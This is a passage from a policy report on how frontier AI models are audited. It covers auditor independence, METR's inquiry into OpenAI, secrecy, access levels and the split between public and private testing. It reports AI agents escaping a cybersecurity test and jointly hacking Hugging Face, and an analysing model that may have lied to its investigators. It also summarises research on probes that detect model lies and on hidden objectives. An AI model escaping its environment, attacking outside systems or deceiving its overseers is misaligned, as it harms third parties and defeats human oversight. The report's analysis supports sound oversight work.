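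A tester at a state institute is more like the lawyers. She can best show her skill by breaking a safeguard that everyone else thought was sound, and its developer may well offer her a job. An official who decides whether a model may go on sale is more like a patent examiner, because he can please a future employer by approving the model but shows no special talent by refusing it.

A ban on joining a developer for two years after leaving government would put off many of the specialists whom state institutes struggle to recruit. A better rule would apply a long ban only to the few officials who can approve or block a release. Technical staff would just have to stop testing a company once they started talking to it about a job.

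#### Pressure from ministers

Politicians can capture a testing body without help from industry. CAISI's change of mission, for example, gave the agency that tests American developers the additional job of opposing foreign rules on them. A minister who has promised that AI will bring growth may not want to hear that the country's leading model is dangerous. Paying testers differently or rotating them would do little to prevent this. Ministers have less influence over a private auditor, although a minister's department may control its licence.

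### METR's inquiry into OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a cybersecurity test and worked together to hack Hugging Face. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they learned from OpenAI's records. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Their inquiry shows how a tester can depend on a developer without charging it a fee.

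METR's policy is not to take payment for such assessments, but it does accept free computing credits. Over six days at OpenAI's offices, the team used credits worth about $400,000 to analyse OpenAI's own records, so the credits were more like access to equipment than a fee. Most of the criticism has focused on the amount, which is close to what AVERI budgets for one employee for a year. The credits would be more worrying if METR could spend them on its other projects, or if it came to rely on a steady supply.

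OpenAI's control over the inquiry was more serious. OpenAI set the dates that the team would examine and agreed with the team on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had asked for. The agreement left out whether the agents' behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and whether its planned fixes were adequate. A regulator would probably most want answers to those three questions.

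OpenAI gave the team about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work, including their private reasoning, and nine of its researchers answered questions. The team could not collect its own data from OpenAI's systems or run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI had also blocked its own researchers from using that model.

There was too much material for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. An investigator could reduce this risk by repeating part of the analysis with another company's model, if OpenAI allowed its records to be shared outside the company.

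The team wrote in a footnote that METR relies on good working relationships with companies, and that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. These concerns "impacted judgment calls" as the team drafted and edited the report and negotiated with OpenAI over what to remove. The team stands by its conclusions.

The investigators deserve credit for admitting this, which few hired auditors would do. The report also contains much that embarrasses OpenAI, and when the team complained of gaps in the data, OpenAI invited it back twice. Each visit led to substantial revisions, which supports letting investigators build up knowledge of a company. There is no sign that the findings are false, but readers can't tell which sentences would have been more critical if METR had not needed OpenAI to invite it again.

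The team was neither a hired auditor nor a fully outside researcher by the definitions used here. A state investigator with legal powers could have chosen its own questions and would not have had to worry about being invited back. Britain's AI Security Institute, which lacks such powers, would have been in much the same position as METR.

#### Friends and funders

METR is one of twelve groups in the AI Evaluator Forum, which promotes independent evaluation. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that many of these groups are too close to the industry and to each other. For instance, a METR board member was a founding adviser to Transluce, and the head of a third group, Guidelight, once advised OpenAI on policy and ethics. Bak-Coleman also points out that much of the field grew on money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to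 do the most good and has heavily funded AI safety.

These ties create an opportunity for capture, but they don't show that anybody changed a finding. Some are hard to avoid because so few people know how to test frontier models. A former OpenAI employee may be sympathetic to the company, or she may have left because she disagreed with it.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines the forum's standard for independence. Bak-Coleman imagines a man who leaves an AI company, gives his shares to his sister and sets up an evaluation group with money from their father's charity. While he is testing the company's model, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary. According to Bak-Coleman, the standard's check on employment misses pending job offers, and its rules let donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The standard also can't stop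 a developer from using future access as leverage, the pressure METR described.

The forum could easily close some of these gaps by requiring evaluators to declare job offers and large donors to declare their investments. It can't solve the access problem by itself, because only a law can give a tester the right to come back after a bad report.

### Remedies

#### Assigning auditors and pooling the money

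The Gujarat trial suggests that someone other than the developer should choose the auditor. Random assignment is a simple way to do this, but it works best when any auditor can do any job. If only one firm can safely test a model's knowledge of nerve agents, the choice can't be random. With three qualified firms it can be, but a developer would still meet each of them often and have reason to stay on good terms with all three.

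Random assignment would also undo much of what Hadfield and Clark wanted from a regulatory market, because auditors that can't win clients have less reason to invent better or cheaper tests. The government could replace that incentive by giving more work to auditors that find more planted weaknesses, much as the Gujarat researchers paid more for accurate readings.

If a compulsory industry fee goes into a pooled fund that pays the auditors, a developer can't punish an auditor by withholding payment. But whoever runs the fund then has power over every auditor, because an auditor that offends them may have no other source of work. If developers hired auditors directly, an auditor with six possible clients could survive offending one. Officials must also set the price of audits, and if they set it too low, even independent auditors will do shallow tests.

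The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) combines these ideas. A federal clearinghouse would accredit and oversee auditors, collect fees from the industry and assign each job to an auditor. Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose that Congress set this up, partly because they think recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. They would therefore have private auditors run the tests under government oversight.

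The fee would be opt-in, which is the plan's biggest weakness. A developer that expects a bad result could avoid both the fee and the auditor. Congress could solve this by combining the clearinghouse with the FRONTIER Act, which would require very large developers to use an IVO but let them choose which one. Political pressure is a harder problem. If presidents can pressure federal agencies, they can also pressure a federal clearinghouse, perhaps to accredit only friendly auditors, though it would be harder for them to change the result of a particular test.

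#### Banning other business

A government can forbid auditors from selling anything else to the developers they audit. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, proposes a similar rule for evaluators who work inside a developer's offices. They would have no other significant commercial business with that developer and take no reward that depends on their findings. The letter also proposes that frontier developers should not own or govern the organisations that evaluate them.

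What happened at Andersen is a good reason for such a ban, but the ban would make a shortage of auditors worse, since some firms need other income between model releases. A ban that covers only work for the developers a firm audits would still let it work for hospitals or banks. That seems a reasonable compromise, though it would be hard on a firm whose only expertise is in frontier models.

Banning auditors from selling other services also leaves the main incentive in place, because an auditor that sells only audits still wants the developer to hire it again next year. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. A ban on consulting could contribute to that if it made auditors look independent while developers still chose them.

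#### Making insurers pay for mistakes

Under the compulsory insurance that LawAI proposes, developers would still choose their assessor, who would have to pay for its mistakes. LawAI adds that an insurer may care more about safety than its customers do. A homeowner who fireproofs a house gets only part of the benefit, because the neighbours' houses also become safer. A company that insures the whole street gets the whole benefit, so it has more reason to pay for fireproofing.

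At the moment, though, insurers don't want this business. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that US state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. Insurers don't know how often AI will cause losses or how large they could be, and they can't see how carefully a customer manages its models. One faulty model could also lead to thousands of claims at once. OpenAI can reportedly get only about $300 million of cover.

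Such a low limit would give an insurer little financial reason to help prevent a catastrophe. In the earlier example, the model adds a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a $500 billion attack. If better testing halved that chance, it would prevent an average of $250 million of damage a year. But an insurer whose cover stops at $300 million would save only $150,000 a year, so it would not pay for tests that cost $3–5 million. If the law required $10 billion of cover, the insurer would save $5 million a year and might pay for the tests, but it isn't clear that any insurer would sell that much cover.

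The government could take the insurer's place. Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory fee on each training run above a certain amount of computing power, priced according to the risk and paid into an AI disaster insurance programme. The programme wouldn't depend on private insurers taking part. However, Trout recommends basing the fee on effective computing power, and a fee that depended on nothing else would charge a careless developer the same as a careful one. To reward care, the programme would still need testers to measure it.

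Private insurers also need auditors to find out what their customers are doing, and CSIS recommends that governments license independent verification organizations for this purpose. Insurance would therefore change who hires private auditors rather than replace them. An auditor working for the insurer would have much less reason to hide a danger, because the insurer would pay for the damage.

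## Secrecy: what testers may see and publish

Even an auditor with no reason to hide a danger may not be allowed to describe it. In November 2026 METR published an assessment of Anthropic's research after the company had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Secrecy can also limit the test itself if the developer keeps testers from seeing the parts of a model they need to examine. Some of this secrecy protects profits, some protects the public, and withholding a single fact often does both. For example, a method for making a model better at hacking would help both a rival company and a criminal.

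### Four kinds of secret

Testers may have to keep confidential a developer's model weights and trade secrets, findings that could help an attacker, classified information about threats, and their own test questions. The table shows who could reasonably hold each and what would oblige them to keep it confidential.

| Secret | Licensed private auditor | State testing body | Outside researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
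| Weights and trade secrets | Yes, on the developer's machines, under contract | Yes, under contract and sometimes criminal law | Seldom sees them |
| Findings that could help attackers | Yes, under contract | Yes, and the state can classify them | Yes, but mostly by custom |
| Classified knowledge of threats | Only staff with security clearance | Yes, under secrecy laws | No |
| Test questions | Yes, out of self-interest | Yes, and the state can classify them | Yes, until publication |

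Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model and train away its safeguards. Testers can run most tests on the developer's machines, without keeping a copy of the weights. Training methods are harder to protect, because a tester who has read about them still knows them after changing jobs. A private auditor's duty of confidentiality comes mainly from its contract, and the developer can sue if the auditor breaks it. US federal employees who leak a company's trade secrets commit a crime under the Trade Secrets Act. The EU's AI Act requires confidentiality from officials and from the outside experts who help them enforce it.

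These duties do not prevent theft. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to public AI models and used a large amount of its credits. In May attackers probed its public systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point METR had accidentally left exposed. The attempt failed, and METR believes that neither group saw anything sensitive. It called both incidents near misses and spent more on security. A small university group would probably be easier to steal from, so it makes sense for such groups to test model weights where they are already held instead of storing their own copies.

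Findings about software flaws become less dangerous once someone fixes the flaw. Anthropic at first shared its hacking model Mythos under a restricted programme, Project Glasswing. According to Gizmodo, it later loosened the secrecy so that findings could spread more widely, and the security chief of the internet company Cloudflare wrote publicly about what his company had learned. But no software update protects people from a method for making a pathogen. Contracts can bind private auditors to silence about such a method, and a state can classify it. Outside researchers are usually bound only by the custom of warning the developer before publishing.

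State testers who leak classified information can face prosecution. In Britain, the Official Secrets Act 1989 makes certain damaging disclosures a crime for civil servants and government contractors. A government could clear a few of a private auditor's staff to see the same information, but those staff could then tell their client very little about why its model had failed.

Governments sometimes extend this secrecy to their own procedures. Groups from the left and the right jointly wrote to ask the Trump administration to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) quotes their warning that a lack of accountability would probably reduce public trust. They have a good point, since a government can protect its sources and still publish who reviews a model, for how long and with what powers.

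Testers need to keep their questions secret, because if they leak, a developer can train its model on the answers, which makes the score meaningless. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to protect their criteria from this kind of gaming. This is difficult when testers query a model through the developer's service, because the developer's logs record every question. Testers could avoid this by running the model on machines that neither side can search alone, or by using privacy tools like those OpenMined proposed to NTIA.

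Secrecy also lets a tester change the questions after the test to get the result it wants. Publishing a digital fingerprint of the questions before the test would prevent this. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the questions, but an inspector who later sees them can use it to confirm that they are the originals.

### What black-box testing can establish

A tester who can only send prompts can prove that a model fails, by showing an example. She can also estimate how often it fails in ordinary use. Suppose she sends 3,000 questions drawn at random from those real users ask, and the model handles them all properly. A model that failed on 1 question in 1,000 would have only a 5% chance of doing this, so the tested model's failure rate is probably lower than that.

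Passing this test is less reassuring than it seems, because a model that fails once in 2,000 questions would still pass 22% of the time. At a million questions a day, that model would fail about 500 times daily. These figures also assume that questions are chosen at random, whereas a terrorist would choose ones likely to make the model fail.

Black-box testers also can't easily tell whether a harmless answer came from missing knowledge, a safeguard, poor prompts or the model detecting a test. Deeper access helps separate these explanations. If testers can fine-tune the model to stop refusing, they can see which harmful answers it can give. With the weights, they can calculate, rather than guess, which changes to a prompt make a forbidden answer more likely. Training records can show whether the developer trained the model on the test.

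In a 2024 paper, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that auditors need more than the ability to query a model and see its outputs. They reviewed existing methods of attacking and interpreting models and ran no new experiment. They also wanted auditors to see code, documents and the results of internal tests, and thought secure facilities and legal agreements could keep leaks under control.

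#### Measuring the value of access

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated three kinds of audit to try to measure how much access an audit needs. In each, they trained a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's job, and varied the probe's size, how much of the audited model it could see and how many queries it could make.

In one audit for bias, Goyal and colleagues built 1,650 small models with different degrees of bias and used a probe to estimate the gap between each model's average predictions for two groups. For all but the smallest probes, raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Seeing inside the model cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between outputs, which any customer can see.

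Another audit looked for a form of cheating in which the developer responds to an auditor's query with the model's answer to a different input. The auditor's test for telling honest answers from false ones was scored on a scale from 0.5, no better than guessing, to 1, which is perfect. When the auditor had access only to the model's final decisions, the test scored about 0.5 however many queries the auditor made. Access to the raw number behind each decision raised the score by 0.08 on average, and access to the model's internal calculations raised it by roughly another 0.11.

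The third audit tried to catch language models lying. It used four models with public weights, the largest with 72 billion parameters, and recorded conversations in which each had either told the truth or lied on instruction. The scores work in the same way:

| What the probe had | Average score |
|---|---|
| 3,000 conversations, no view of internal calculations | 0.90 |
| 100 conversations, one internal layer | 0.92 |
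| 3,000 conversations, one internal layer | 0.98 |

A model's internal layers are the stages of calculation between its input and output. The layer nearest the output gave almost all the benefit, and each additional layer added 0.01 or less. If this result held more widely, a developer could share enough for a lie detector to work without handing over the whole model.

However, with the most data and full access, the probes scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on but averaged only 0.67 on kinds they had not seen before, such as a model falsely denying that it has harmful knowledge. For some lies, more access or more data made the probes worse, perhaps because they learned details that mattered only in the training examples.

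These audits were much simpler than a test for dangerous abilities. The bias and cheating audits used tiny models with five inputs each. "Compute" referred to the size of the probe, so the results don't show how much computing a tester needs to run hundreds of agents or search for attacks. The probes also learned from examples already labelled as true or false, which an auditor investigating a new model may not have.

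Still, Goyal and colleagues give regulators a good reason to match an auditor's access to the question being asked. An outside researcher who wants to measure bias may need more queries but no secrets. Someone checking whether the developer has tampered with the test needs to see inside the model, and extra queries can't replace that access. Goyal and colleagues also describe an earlier exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data discovered its hidden objective, while a team that could only query it did not. Requiring full access for every audit would cause disputes over trade secrets that some audits could avoid.

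### The dispute over publication

Testers who have access to a model are not always free to publish what they find. A contract can give the developer some control over a private auditor's report, and classification can prevent a government tester from disclosing findings. Outside researchers who have signed no agreement don't need approval to publish, although some have faced legal threats.

Dario Amodei said in September 2026 that the evaluators Anthropic had promised to let into its offices should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. The AI Evaluator Forum replied with an open letter setting out its conditions. These included freedom to publish, protection from retaliation and the same access as the company's own assessors, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs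 want full access* (2026).

Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported on 13 October, however, that in private talks both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Its sources, two unnamed people familiar with the talks, said the companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Another person, who knew about earlier dealings with the laboratories, said that information a company considers valuable can also be what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions.

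The companies were still asking for strict control on 5 October, but Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it keeps a right to review and approve reports by new firms while those firms learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it removes confidential details but doesn't ask to approve whole reports, and that evaluators can say when it has made large cuts.

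Anthropic's rule is the more worrying of the two. Reviewing a new firm's work makes some sense because new firms are more likely to make mistakes, but they also have the least bargaining power and the most to gain from a second contract. Anthropic could correct factual errors without having to approve the result.

Two other ideas in the talks could make evaluators more dependent on the companies they test. One was to have company employees watch the evaluators work, which might stop other employees from speaking frankly to them. The other was to stop evaluators from working at two companies at once, which would protect trade secrets but give an evaluator more to lose by offending its only client.

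#### The terms that followed

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's account of its agreement, under which six Apollo staff will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company, and will publish two reports.

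OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

These are fairly good terms for a voluntary arrangement. Readers can at least learn that something is missing and how much it matters, even if they may not learn what it is. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the programme fell short of Sam Altman's promise of employee-level access.

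### Verdicts based on undisclosed facts

Under an agreement of this kind with METR, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could say that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on what was missing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes the missing evidence in general terms, though some of it was hard to describe without revealing it. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers.

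METR could still publish its main conclusion. It judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration.

METR could also correct an impression Anthropic had left. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of that document put the central estimate of the speedup just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. No outside researcher could have made this correction, because it required reading the private version.

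But readers can't check METR's reasoning. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the full text or the missing information. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

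#### The case for showing the evidence

An evaluator may see private facts and publish a conclusion that depends on them without stating them. Buck, who writes on the forum LessWrong and works at Redwood Research, calls this "evidence-laundering", though he doesn't mean it as an insult. He doesn't apply the term to a stated fact that readers must take on trust, such as "the model completed 40 of 50 tasks". He also distinguishes a company's secrets from the evaluator's own. METR and Britain's AI Security Institute may withhold details of their dangerous-capability tests even when the developer has nothing to hide.

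Readers who can't see an evaluator's evidence and reasoning don't know how much to trust a pass, because a careful evaluator and a careless one can publish identical verdicts. Suppose one model in five is dangerous and both evaluators pass every safe model, but the careful one also passes 5% of dangerous models and the careless one passes half of them. A pass from the careful evaluator lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to about 1%, while a pass from the careless one lowers it only to about 11%.

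Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's OpenAI inquiry, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Cotra accepts that readers must trust evaluators not to lie, but thinks they shouldn't also have to trust evaluators' scientific judgement. Published evidence would also let other developers copy safety methods that work, bring in scientists who don't profit from faster development, and help everyone see which evaluators are good.

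#### The case for keeping some of it back

Brundage and colleagues reply that many details are rightly confidential and take an expert to interpret. They propose publishing a summary or a redacted report and giving the full version to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators. Companies already share secrets with financial auditors and potential buyers on similar terms.

If auditors insisted on publishing everything, some developers would refuse them access, and the public would learn less. Publishing a detailed account of how testers got past a safeguard also helps attackers. Even an account of how AI speeds up research might help a careless rival catch up, which is the danger Anthropic pointed to. But Anthropic also has a commercial reason to keep such information from rivals, so someone other than the company should decide whether the danger is real.

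The comparison with financial auditing is of limited help because accountants apply public rules, which let investors make sense of a clean audit without seeing every invoice. Cotra points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. A private finding that a developer has followed clear, public rules could be quite useful, but if an evaluator privately concludes that "the risk is low" with no agreed way to measure it, readers have to trust the evaluator's opinion.

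One way to make developers share more is to assume the worst about anything they withhold. AI Lab Watch, which rated developers' safety practices, once gave Google a poor mark for security because the company had disclosed little about it. Buck recalls that this made some people at Google DeepMind take the ratings less seriously. A regulator could do this more effectively than a rating website because it could penalize developers who don't provide evidence.

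### When the developer disputes a hazard

Suppose a tester concludes that a new model would help a chemistry graduate make a nerve agent. If the developer replies that every step is in a textbook and that the tester overestimated how much the model adds, people have to decide whether to worry.

A licensed private auditor's contract determines what it can tell the public. Under terms like Apollo's, the auditor could publish its conclusion and say that the developer disagreed. If the developer asked it to remove confidential evidence, such as records of what the model learned in training, the auditor could explain how much its conclusion depended on that evidence. Under the terms Anthropic keeps for new firms, the developer might refuse to approve the report, and the public might hear nothing. Under the FRONTIER Act, the report would go to the government and the developer at the same time,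 so at least an official could judge the dispute.

A state body could warn ministers at once, but it might not be able to explain its findings publicly. Suppose its chemists know from intelligence that a particular group is stuck on one step, and they find that the model explains it. They could tell the public that the model gives help beyond what is in textbooks, but not how they know. The developer might not learn the reason either, which would make it hard to give the developer a fair chance to respond. What the state body can publish might also depend on its agreement with the developer, unless a law such as the EU's gave it access.

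Some governments have another reason to stay silent. If the hazard were a new way to break into computers, an intelligence agency might want to use it before anyone fixed it. Trump's June order gives the NSA, which collects foreign intelligence, a role in deciding which models need review. A civilian body required to report such flaws to those who can fix them would reduce this danger.

An outside researcher could publish on the day she found the problem. She would have used the version on sale, so the developer couldn't object that she had tested it with the safeguards off. But she might not be able to tell a working chemical recipe from one that only looked plausible, and publishing the whole exchange could help somebody use it. If she reported the flaw privately first, the developer might fix it and then deny that it was ever serious, when nobody else could still reproduce her result.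 She could protect herself by asking a second researcher or a state institute to repeat the test before the fix, and then publishing an account without the chemical details.

In most versions of this case, the tester could safely publish a short notice that names the model and version, describes the hazard in general terms and gives the tester's confidence in the finding. The notice would also include the developer's objection and list what the tester left out and who asked for each omission. A second tester with a right to see the full evidence could then publish whether it agreed.

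## Dividing the tests between private and public bodies

A model can go through several kinds of test before its release, and a government can assign them to different testers. For example, its own virologists could check whether the model helps with biological weapons, while a private firm runs a benchmark (a fixed set of questions with known answers). Stein and colleagues based their rule for dividing the work on how older industries do it. Brundage and colleagues, in their January 2026 paper, designed a system in which private auditors do most of the testing and public bodies supervise them. The two proposals agree about routine tests but assign the most dangerous ones to different testers.

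### Nine audit systems

Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing systems, eight American and one European, to see where public bodies do the work themselves. They rated each industry on how badly it could harm outsiders, how uncertain that harm is, how costly it is to check a company's claims and how sensitive the information is. They call these four factors together "criticality". They also rated how far a few companies dominate each industry, and ranked the systems by how much of the auditing public bodies do.

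| What auditors check | Harm to outsiders | Uncertainty | Cost of checking | Sensitivity | Market concentration | Public role (1 = largest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | High | Medium | Medium | High | High | 1 |
| Aircraft | Medium | Medium | High | High | High | 2 |
| Medical software | High | Medium | High | Low | Low | 3 |
| Large online platforms (EU) | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | High | 4 |
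| Cybersecurity of defence contractors | Medium | Low | Low | High | High | 5 |
| Cybersecurity of power grids | High | Low | Low | High | Medium | 6 |
| Radio devices | Low | Low | Medium | High | Low | 7–9 |
| Company accounts | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | Low | 7–9 |
| Ratings of securities | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | 7–9 |

Nuclear plants and power grids are the most useful comparison for AI. A failure at either could do great harm, and auditors of both see sensitive information. Yet government inspectors check the cybersecurity of nuclear plants, while outside auditors do most of the checking for the grid and the regulator mainly helps to set standards. By these ratings, the risks to the grid are better understood and compliance is cheaper to check. Nine cases can't prove that this explains the difference, but if it does, government bodies should run biological-weapons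 tests of AI models for now, because there is no standard way to run them.

The ratings are rougher than they look. Stein and colleagues, for example, rated the harm from bad securities ratings as "low" based on the risk of a technical failure at a large bank, but misleading ratings contributed to the financial crisis of 2008. Some entries also contradict the study's own cut-offs. The study records concentration in the market for defence contractors' cybersecurity as high, although the market scores 176 on an index where "high" starts at 1,000. The entries for power grids and radio devices are each off by one level. Correcting these three entries would leave the same four systems with the highest overall scores.

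The ranking is also based on who is formally responsible, so aircraft come second even though, according to Brundage and colleagues, Boeing itself was certifying 96% of the 737 MAX's parts.

Stein and colleagues acknowledge a more serious limit, which is that they describe who audits in each industry but don't measure whether one arrangement works better than another, or show that high criticality causes governments to step in. They assume that a system works well when the auditor suits the conditions. That is plausible, but a rule drawn from existing systems could repeat those systems' mistakes. For example, their approach suggests that private firms are well suited to rating securities, which is roughly what governments believed before the 2008 financial crisis.

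### The three-step rule

The three stages of an audit are developing the test, collecting the evidence and judging it. For a benchmark, this means choosing the questions, running the model on them, and deciding whether the score is acceptable or more tests are needed. Different bodies can do different stages. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government checks the auditors. At nuclear plants, public inspectors and the company's staff both collect evidence, but a public body judges it.

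Stein and colleagues then propose three steps for choosing the auditor:

1. Decide whether the audit is critical. If it is, give it to a public body or to private experts whom a public body appoints. A company should choose its own auditor only when the risks are well understood and the test is standardised.
2. Ask who has the staff, skills and access to do the work efficiently, or could build them. This matters more when the audit isn't critical. If there are many audits and they involve no sensitive information, private firms can do them.
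3. Pick the kind of auditor that best fits the answers.

For advanced AI, this rule puts public bodies directly in charge of tests that concern critical risks, require looking at the model's internals and involve sensitive information. Private firms would do benchmarks, reviews of company governance and most security audits, and the government would accredit these firms and punish bad work.

How much of the testing goes to the state depends on how dangerous the models are. Stein and colleagues scored each industry from 1 to 3 by averaging the five ratings in the table with two more, for public interest and scarcity of skills. Power-grid cybersecurity scored 1.86 and nuclear cybersecurity 2.66. They gave advanced AI a range of 1.7 to 2.86. Someone who expects models to stay fairly harmless could therefore accept the rule and still leave nearly all the testing to private auditors.

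The division is also meant to change over time. Stein and colleagues say that in aviation, medical devices and some kinds of cybersecurity, public bodies learned from years of access to companies' information, wrote more standardized guidelines and gradually let private auditors take over.

### The case for mostly private auditing

Brundage and colleagues argue that AI models change quickly and that testing them takes rare skills and long access to company secrets. Most governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists and to adapt to new kinds of model, while private auditors can pay more and grow faster. They also argue that an unregulated market could produce audits that are only for show, so governments should set minimum standards, accredit auditors and punish negligent ones, as already happens in accountancy.

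The claim about hiring fits the United States better than Britain. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with accountancy is less encouraging than it sounds. They discuss Enron and the German payments company Wirecard, and conclude that audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud.

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. A level 1 audit takes a few weeks and relies heavily on what the developer says. Level 2 takes months, and auditors see some of the model's internals, interview staff and repeat some of the developer's own tests. Level 3 takes years, and auditors can examine anything in the company. Level 4 should catch even a developer determined to cheat, so that rival countries could rely on it in a treaty. They recommend level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 soon for the leading companies. They thought level 4 might be possible in late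 2027 at the earliest.

#### Does private auditing spread power?

Brundage and colleagues also argue that private auditing limits how much power any one institution has over AI. Governments already write the rules, enforce them and run national security policy. If they did all the testing as well, politically motivated investigations would be more likely.

This argument is stronger for gathering evidence than for deciding what to do about it. Suppose a president wants to punish a developer that has criticised him. He might press a state institute to exaggerate a danger. If a private auditor found no danger, its report would be awkward for the government. But the government would still decide how to respond, and it could threaten the auditor's accreditation.

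Private auditing also spreads power only if auditors differ from one another. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning that evaluators and developers' employees move in the same social circles and think alike about AI's risks, which could create an ideological "monoculture". Five firms with the same training and blind spots would be little better than one. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting several governments appoint and remove board members at the body that oversees auditors. That would make the body harder for one president to control, though the United States may not want to share oversight.

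#### Who wrote and funded it

The paper has nearly 50 authors, and many of their employers could benefit from private auditing. Miles Brundage runs AVERI, and other authors work for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, Fathom and the product-testing company UL Solutions. Two more are from the AI Underwriting Company, which has proposed a standard for insuring AI and helped to fund AVERI. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* lists Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, and employees of leading AI companies among AVERI's other backers.

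University researchers also co-wrote the paper, though its authors don't necessarily endorse every claim, according to a note on the first page. Robert Trager of Oxford co-wrote both this paper and the study by Stein and colleagues.

### Where the two proposals part

The proposals nearly agree on the deepest audits. Stein and colleagues accept private experts if a public body appoints them. Brundage and colleagues want someone other than the developer to pay for level 3 audits, and expect level 4 audits to need government involvement, partly for access to national security information.

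Stein and colleagues disagree with Brundage and colleagues about what to do now. One example is testing whether a model can help with biological weapons, in which testers remove the model's safeguards and look at some of its internals. Stein and colleagues consider this a critical test, so they think the developer shouldn't choose who runs it. Brundage and colleagues say it can be part of a level 2 audit, which an accredited private firm would do under a contract with the developer. They dislike that way of paying auditors and wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026, but the six companies in the White House accord are due to hire auditors they choose themselves by then.

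Much of the disagreement is factual. Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can build enough expertise, while Stein and colleagues think strong public interest in AI makes it possible. A country with a good government institute needs private testers less than one whose institute keeps losing its directors.

They also differ on whether rules can keep a developer's chosen auditor honest. Level 2 relies on disclosure, waiting periods for people who change jobs, and limits on how much of an auditor's income comes from one client. In the Gujarat trial, factories no longer chose or paid their auditors, and nobody has shown that milder rules would work as well for AI.

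Access to state secrets also matters. Brundage and colleagues leave national security information until level 4, which they didn't think anyone could carry out yet. But CAISI's agreements with developers already allow tests in classified settings, so at least one government thinks such information is useful now. Access to it favours government bodies for tests involving biological weapons, but makes little difference to testing whether a chatbot gives bad legal advice.

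Finally, how to divide the tests depends on how soon testing becomes routine. Stein and colleagues' rule would itself allow more private testing if there were a standard biological-weapons test that any competent laboratory could repeat. As long as experts disagree about what a good test looks like, whoever judges the evidence has a lot of discretion, so it matters more whom they depend on.

### One release, four tests

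Suppose a developer is about to release a chatbot that is better at biology than its predecessor, remembers past conversations and will have 50 million users. The table applies the two papers' general rules to this case, since neither paper includes an example like it.

| Test | Collects evidence under the rule of Stein and colleagues | Judges evidence under that rule | Does the test under the plan of Brundage and colleagues |
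|---|---|---|---|
| Biology benchmark | Private auditor | Private auditor, with public supervision | Private auditor |
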